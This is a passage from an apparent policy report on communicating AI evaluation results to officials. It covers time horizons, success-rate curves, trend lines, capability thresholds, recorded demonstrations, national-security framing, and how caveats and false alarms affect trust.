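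The line is just as easy to misread. A time horizon of ten hours refers to how long a person would need for a task, not how long the model can work unsupervised. The model might finish in 20 minutes. The tasks are also mostly programming problems with clear goals and answers that can be checked automatically, so a ten-hour horizon does not mean that the model can do every job that takes a person ten hours.

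The most serious mistake is to forget that the model fails half the time at that length. METR fits a curve in which success becomes less likely as tasks get longer. One way to write it is

p = 1 / (1 + (t / h)ᵇ)

where p is the probability of success, t is the time a person would need, h is the 50% time horizon and b sets how quickly success falls. Consider an invented model that succeeds half the time on ten-hour tasks and 80% of the time on two-hour tasks. These two facts fix the curve, with b at about 0.86, and the rest follows.

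| Required success rate | Longest task, in human working time |
|---|---|
| 50% | 10 hours |
| 80% | 2 hours |
| 95% | About 20 minutes |
| 99% | About 3 minutes |

An agency that wants to replace staff with this model should look at the last row, because it needs the work to be right nearly every time. An official worried about cyberattacks may be right to look at the first row, because an attacker who can easily retry needs to succeed only once. The same graph can therefore give the agency an exaggerated idea of the model's usefulness and the official a fair idea of its danger. The figures for very high success rates also depend heavily on the shape of the curve, and a few badly written tasks could distort them.

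#### Trend lines

A trend line implies a forecast, even if the evaluator does not state one. An ability that doubles every seven months grows about 11-fold in two years, while one that doubles every four months grows 64-fold. A small disagreement about the past growth rate therefore leads to a large difference in the forecast. An evaluator can show this uncertainty by drawing a range of plausible lines beyond the last measurement, or can end the line there.

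The choice of scale on a chart also changes the impression it gives. On an ordinary scale, steady doubling looks almost flat for years and then rises steeply. On a logarithmic scale, where each step up the axis multiplies the value by the same amount, it is a straight line and can look routine. Showing both would help an official understand how the AI Security Institute and the Frontier Model Forum could describe similar progress so differently.

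A change of method can also distort a trend, as may have happened when the AI Security Institute raised the success rate it required on cyber tasks from 50% to 80%. The higher threshold shortens every model's time horizon. It doesn't change the doubling time if success falls off equally quickly for every model as tasks get longer, but if newer models are more consistent, the doubling times at 50% and 80% are not comparable. Business leaders who read the British ministers' letter about faster doubling had no way to know that the change of method might matter.

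#### Thresholds

A capability threshold saves an official from interpreting a score, and it can tie the result to a decision in advance. But it hides how close the result was. If a government sets its danger level at five successes in ten attempts, a model whose true success rate is 40% would reach that level in 37% of tests, and one whose true rate is 60% would fall short in 17%.

The evidence that officials underuse sample sizes is a good argument for thresholds, if experts write them well. A rule could require 100 attempts and call for precautions unless the whole confidence interval for the success rate is below 50%. Experts would then make the statistical judgement when they write the rule, so a minister would not have to make it under pressure. The minister would still need to know why experts chose 50%, because a developer facing a delay will ask.

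#### Live demonstrations

A demonstration shows that a model can do something, which is sometimes all an official needs to know. It shows very little about how often the model succeeds. If a model succeeds in one attempt in ten, a presenter who makes 20 attempts beforehand has an 88% chance of recording at least one success. An official who watches that recording can't tell from it whether the model succeeds one time in ten or nine times in ten.

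The Government Accountability Office's chatbot tests had some of the force of a demonstration, because investigators obtained attack plans from products that anyone could use. But the senator who responded with a hearing had requested the tests, so the case does not show that the vivid scenarios led to the hearing.

A presenter can remove most of the distortion from a recorded demonstration, while keeping most of its impact, by giving the number of attempts before playing it and by also showing a failure. Officials can often learn something useful from a failed attempt, such as which defence stopped the model.

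#### National-security framing

The closest experimental evidence on security framing comes from Schiff and Schiff, whose competition frame drew no more attention than their ethics frame. But the competition frame concerned economic and geopolitical rivalry, so the result may not apply to a warning that a model could help someone attack a power station. Such a warning might work better with a defence committee and worse with officials who hear similar ones every week.

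How a finding is framed can also determine which officials take charge. After the alarm over Claude Mythos Preview, the US government gave the National Security Agency a central role in testing and classified the tests. An evaluator who presents a finding as a national security issue may get a faster response, but may then be unable to publish it, and health or consumer regulators may never see it.

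### Does admitting uncertainty cost trust?

Evaluators may fear that officials will ignore a finding if the report admits uncertainty about it. The experiments offer only indirect evidence on this. Participants in Vivalt and Coville's budget task gave less money to a programme with uncertain results, so admitting uncertainty can weaken the case for acting. But neither they nor the Brazilian mayors rated how much they trusted the researchers, and a person can give a result less weight but trust the researchers more for admitting the uncertainty.

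Councillors in the Danish experiments misread figures that had only one correct interpretation, so a vague caveat would presumably give them even more freedom to see what they wanted. "Results should be interpreted with caution" could support any conclusion. Officials would know exactly which conclusion to avoid if the report instead said, "The test had no active defenders, so we do not know whether the model could attack a large bank."

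A precise caveat can also protect an evaluator's credibility when later results differ. When Mythos Preview failed a simulated attack on industrial equipment, the AI Security Institute declined to conclude that the model was bad at such attacks, so it had nothing to retract when a newer version succeeded. If it had announced that industrial systems were safe from the model, ministers would have had good reason to doubt its next reassurance.

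Warnings can also be used later against the people who issued them. Critics of the Mythos announcement cited OpenAI's 2019 warning about GPT-2 to cast doubt on a different company's warning about a far more capable model. Some of them would probably have been sceptical anyway, but the episode suggests that an overstated warning can damage the credibility of evaluators who had no part in it.

False alarms can quickly reduce an official's trust in an evaluator. For example, an official might be 80% sure that an evaluator is careful, and believe that firm warnings come true 80% of the time when they come from careful evaluators and 30% of the time when they come from careless ones. After one false alarm, the official should be only 53% sure that the evaluator is careful, and after two, 25%.

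If the evaluator had instead described each danger as about 60% likely, and careful evaluators' warnings of this kind come true 60% of the time, the same two false alarms would leave the official 57% sure, with everything else unchanged. The official expected some of these warnings to be wrong, so each mistake lowers the official's confidence less. But a hedged warning may be less likely to make the official act the first time, and if that danger turns out to be real, the evaluator's good reputation will not undo the harm.
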